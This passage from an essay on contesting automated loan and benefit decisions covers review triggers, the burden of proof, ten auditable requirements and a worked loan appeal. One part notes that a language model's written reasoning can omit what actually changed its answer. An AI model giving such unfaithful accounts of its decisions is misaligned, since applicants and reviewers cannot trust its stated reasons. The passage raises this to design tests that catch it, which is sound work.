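Suppose a review corrects half of all mistakes. If wrongly refusing a mortgage causes a loss of 10,000 and a review costs 400, the trigger is 8 per cent. If wrongly refusing a small overdraft causes a loss of 50 and a review costs 20, the trigger is 80 per cent. If 38 of 100 equally accurate models would have approved someone, that would be enough to start the mortgage review but not the overdraft review. But correcting a record and rerunning the formula might cost only 1, which would lower the overdraft trigger to 4 per cent.

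At the second stage, the applicant should win if the bank's own rule, applied to the right facts, more probably than not supports a loan. She shouldn't have to prove that she would have repaid, because nobody can know that. Each side can best prove what it has access to, so she can supply documents about her job or her illness, and the bank can show where its records came from and how well its model works for similar files. If the bank has lost the records needed to settle a point, it should decide again without relying on that point. Otherwise it would gain from keeping poor records, as Houston's school district could when nobody was able to recalculate a teacher's score.

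The burden of proof should be divided differently when an agency accuses somebody of fraud or demands money back. The agency should have to prove its case at the second stage, and a plain denial should be enough to start the review. Robodebt required people to disprove debts that the government had calculated from averages, and many could not. A loan applicant, by contrast, is asking for the bank's money, so the bank can fairly expect her to document any new facts.

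### Ten requirements

The table combines the proposals with lessons from the experiments and cases. Its middle column shows whether each requirement was proposed by researchers or inferred from the evidence.

| Requirement | Origin | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model was used and of how to challenge it | Alfrink and colleagues | Whether a sample of refused applicants know both |
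| The inputs used | Freiesleben and colleagues; Huang and Grote | Whether the values sent to applicants match the bank's log and the original records |
| A reason fixed at decision time | Record-keeping: Alfrink and colleagues. Ban on later reasons: inferred from the *Chenery* case | Whether the stored model gives the same result on the stored inputs, and when the bank recorded its reason |
| A measured test of that reason | Inferred from research on faithfulness | Whether changing the stated feature affects results more than changing another one |
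| Ten what-if queries | Limited queries: Huang and Grote; Freiesleben and colleagues. The number: inferred | Whether the answers match those of the stored model |
| The share of equally accurate models that would have approved her | Freiesleben and colleagues | Whether retraining with new random seeds gives a similar share |
| A channel for facts outside the model | Freiesleben and colleagues; Alfrink and colleagues | Whether decisive documents in test appeals change the outcome and worthless ones don't |
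| A reviewer with power to reverse | Alfrink and colleagues | How many planted errors reviewers find and correct |
| A deadline | Timetable: Moreira and colleagues. Its length: inferred | How long appeals take, including the slowest tenth |
| Correction of like cases | Inferred from Robodebt | Whether other people with the same error also got a new decision |

The notice should also state what people can contest, who may contest it, who is accountable, and what type of review they will get. Lyons, Velloso and Miller list these in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) as matters that policymakers have to settle first.

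A reason fixed at the time of the decision can still be false, so the standard should also require a controlled test of the reason. Suppose that 1,000 refusal letters give a short time in the job as the reason. An auditor changes time in the job to five years in every file, and 700 refusals become approvals. As a control, the auditor returns to the original files and changes a feature that the letters didn't mention, and 680 refusals become approvals. The first result is therefore weak evidence for the stated reason, which did hardly better than an arbitrary one because many of these applicants were so close to the threshold that almost any improvement would have helped.

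The number of queries is a compromise between letting applicants test a decision and protecting the bank's formula. With four features, ten queries cover all four single changes and all six pairs. The pairs would expose a model that penalises two characteristics only in combination. The bank could answer just "approved" or "refused". Ten such answers have at most 1,024 possible patterns, too few for one person to recover the formula precisely, though many people could pool their results. For a model with 20 features, single changes and pairs would take 210 queries, so applicants would have to choose which to run, and an auditor could run the rest on a sample of files.

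### The loan refusal, step by step

Suppose the invented bank adopts these requirements. It tells the applicant that her refusal came from a formula, lists the four values the formula used, and explains how to appeal. The list shows two missed payments, but she recognises only one. The bank has also stored its reason for refusing her, which is that she has not been in her job long enough.

That reason only partly passes the test, because changing any one of her four features to the average would get her the loan, and changing her missed payments would raise her score the most. The bank can truthfully say that her time in the job counted against her, but not that it was the only reason or the main one.

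She uses one query to test a file with a single missed payment, and it is approved. She now knows that the error matters, so she sends in the credit bureau's letter. The reviewer checks it, corrects the file and gets a probability of 0.69. If 95 of the 100 retrained models also approve the corrected file, the bank has little reason to doubt that result. The reviewer reverses the refusal within, say, two weeks. If she had to wait longer, she could lose whatever she wanted the loan for, and in the case study by Moreira and colleagues appeals often took more than 30 days.

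The bank then has to find out how the error happened. It matches records by name alone, so it may have refused other applicants because of a namesake too. The bank must identify every refusal that relied on such a match, check the records and decide those cases again, whether or not the applicants appealed.

If both missed payments had been hers, the outcome would be less certain. The 38 models that approve her would justify a review, and she could send in her contract for the better-paid job. The reviewer couldn't use the formula to decide how much the contract should count, so he would have to use his judgement. He might still refuse her, even if the bank met all ten requirements. The requirements also wouldn't help her argue that a threshold of 0.60 is too strict. Dignum and colleagues would let her raise that objection, because their dialogue allows arguments about values and norms as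 well as facts.

### How demands should vary with the stakes

Moreira and colleagues would match the safeguards to the risk of a decision and to how much it relies on AI. They classify their loan system as medium risk, although the EU's AI Act treats systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk. A standard that depended on such labels would give institutions a reason to argue for a lower risk label. The likely loss to the person is easier to estimate.

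For a small overdraft, the bank could automatically provide the notice, the inputs and the stored reason, and rerun the formula whenever someone corrects an entry. It could test its reasons and retrain its model once a year on a sample of files. A mortgage applicant should get all ten requirements in her own case. For an accusation of benefit fraud, the reviewer should come from outside the agency, the claimant should have help from someone who understands the system, and payments should continue until the review ends. Huang and Grote suggest a case worker to provide this help, and the other two conditions are inferences from Robodebt.

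### What an opaque language model would fail

Suppose the bank instead rents a language model that it can't inspect. The model could meet some requirements more easily than the formula. For instance, it can read the new job contract and take it into account. The notice, the deadline and the human reviewer don't depend on the type of model.

The bank would first struggle to meet the requirement of a fixed reason. It can store what the model wrote, but if the supplier updates or withdraws the model, nobody can rerun the decision. The test of the reason is a bigger obstacle because, as Young's experiments showed, a model's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer. The bank therefore couldn't rely on the model's self-explanation and would have to find the reason by experiment, changing details of the file. It could show the applicant the text it gave the model, but not which parts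 affected the decision.

Each what-if query would have to be run repeatedly, because the model may give different verdicts on the same file. At 30 runs for each version, ten queries and the original file would take 330 runs. That is probably affordable, since an automated investigation of one case can cost a dollar or two. The bank couldn't retrain the model to measure predictive multiplicity, but it could reword the model's instructions in ways that shouldn't matter and report how often the verdict changed. This test wouldn't show how models trained differently would decide.

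A bank that kept its own unchanging copy of a language model would avoid the first problem but not the others. The bank might do better to let the model read documents and enter facts into a simple formula. The applicant could then check each entry, and a reviewer would still have to consider whatever didn't fit the formula.

### Objections

The requirements would cost money, but some are cheaper than they look. For example, the bank needs to train its 100 extra models only once to score every applicant with them. Human review is the main expense, and the triggering standard limits it. Institutions may also complain that nobody asks as much of human decision makers, but access to the file, a fixed reason and an independent reviewer would be just as useful to someone whom a loan officer had refused.

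People might also use what they learn to game the model. This is mostly a danger for recourse, because contesting a decision depends on what was true when the bank made it. If the bank refused an applicant because of a correct debt ratio of 45 per cent, learning that 39 would have been enough doesn't help her reverse the refusal, but it could help her disguise her debts next time. The bank can reduce that risk by asking for evidence that a change is real and by giving less weight to features that people can alter on paper.

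Trade secrets are a better reason for controlling who sees the model than for refusing to let anyone test it. Alfrink and colleagues suggest showing secret material to a trusted third party, perhaps in a secure computing environment. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A bank might use one to prove that it had applied the same formula to every applicant. The proof would rule out special treatment, but it wouldn't establish that the formula was a good one.

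Another worry is that contestability would make decisions less accurate. Complex models often predict better than simple ones, but a bank could keep using them under all ten requirements, since an auditor can run the tests without understanding how the model works inside. The reviewers are a more likely source of error. Alfrink and colleagues warn that human intervention can be biased and lead to worse outcomes than the model alone, and they recommend comparing the two. A bank can make part of this comparison by checking whether people who win their appeals repay. At a threshold of 0.60, at least 60 per cent of them should. If only 104 of 200 (52 per cent) did, the reviewers would probably be approving people too readily. Repayments wouldn't show which applicants the reviewers had wrongly turned down.

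The most serious objection is that auditing whole systems would protect people better than individual challenges. Huang and Grote describe several versions of this view. In one, researchers would assess a model's effects on society. In another, which Grote proposed with a co-author, independent institutions would establish that a model is safe, as they do with medicines. Audits also protect people who never appeal, who make up nearly nine in ten of those refused in Medicare Advantage. The experts whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed said that neither explanations nor challenges are effective if the policy behind a system is flawed. In October 2024, civil society organisations criticised the French fraud detection system as discriminatory and ineffective, a complaint about the whole system that a single household could not easily have made.

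Huang and Grote reply that relying on such measures alone takes away people's ability to act for themselves. A further, practical objection is that audits are good at finding common faults but bad at finding rare ones. Suppose an auditor examines 500 refusals chosen at random. If a fault affects one refusal in a hundred, the sample has an over 99 per cent chance of including at least one example. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance is about 5 per cent. Confusion between namesakes could well be that rare, and an auditor who saw such a file might not recognise the mistake, whereas the applicant knows at once that the payment isn't hers. After one successful appeal, the auditor would know to check how the bank matches names and could look directly for other cases.
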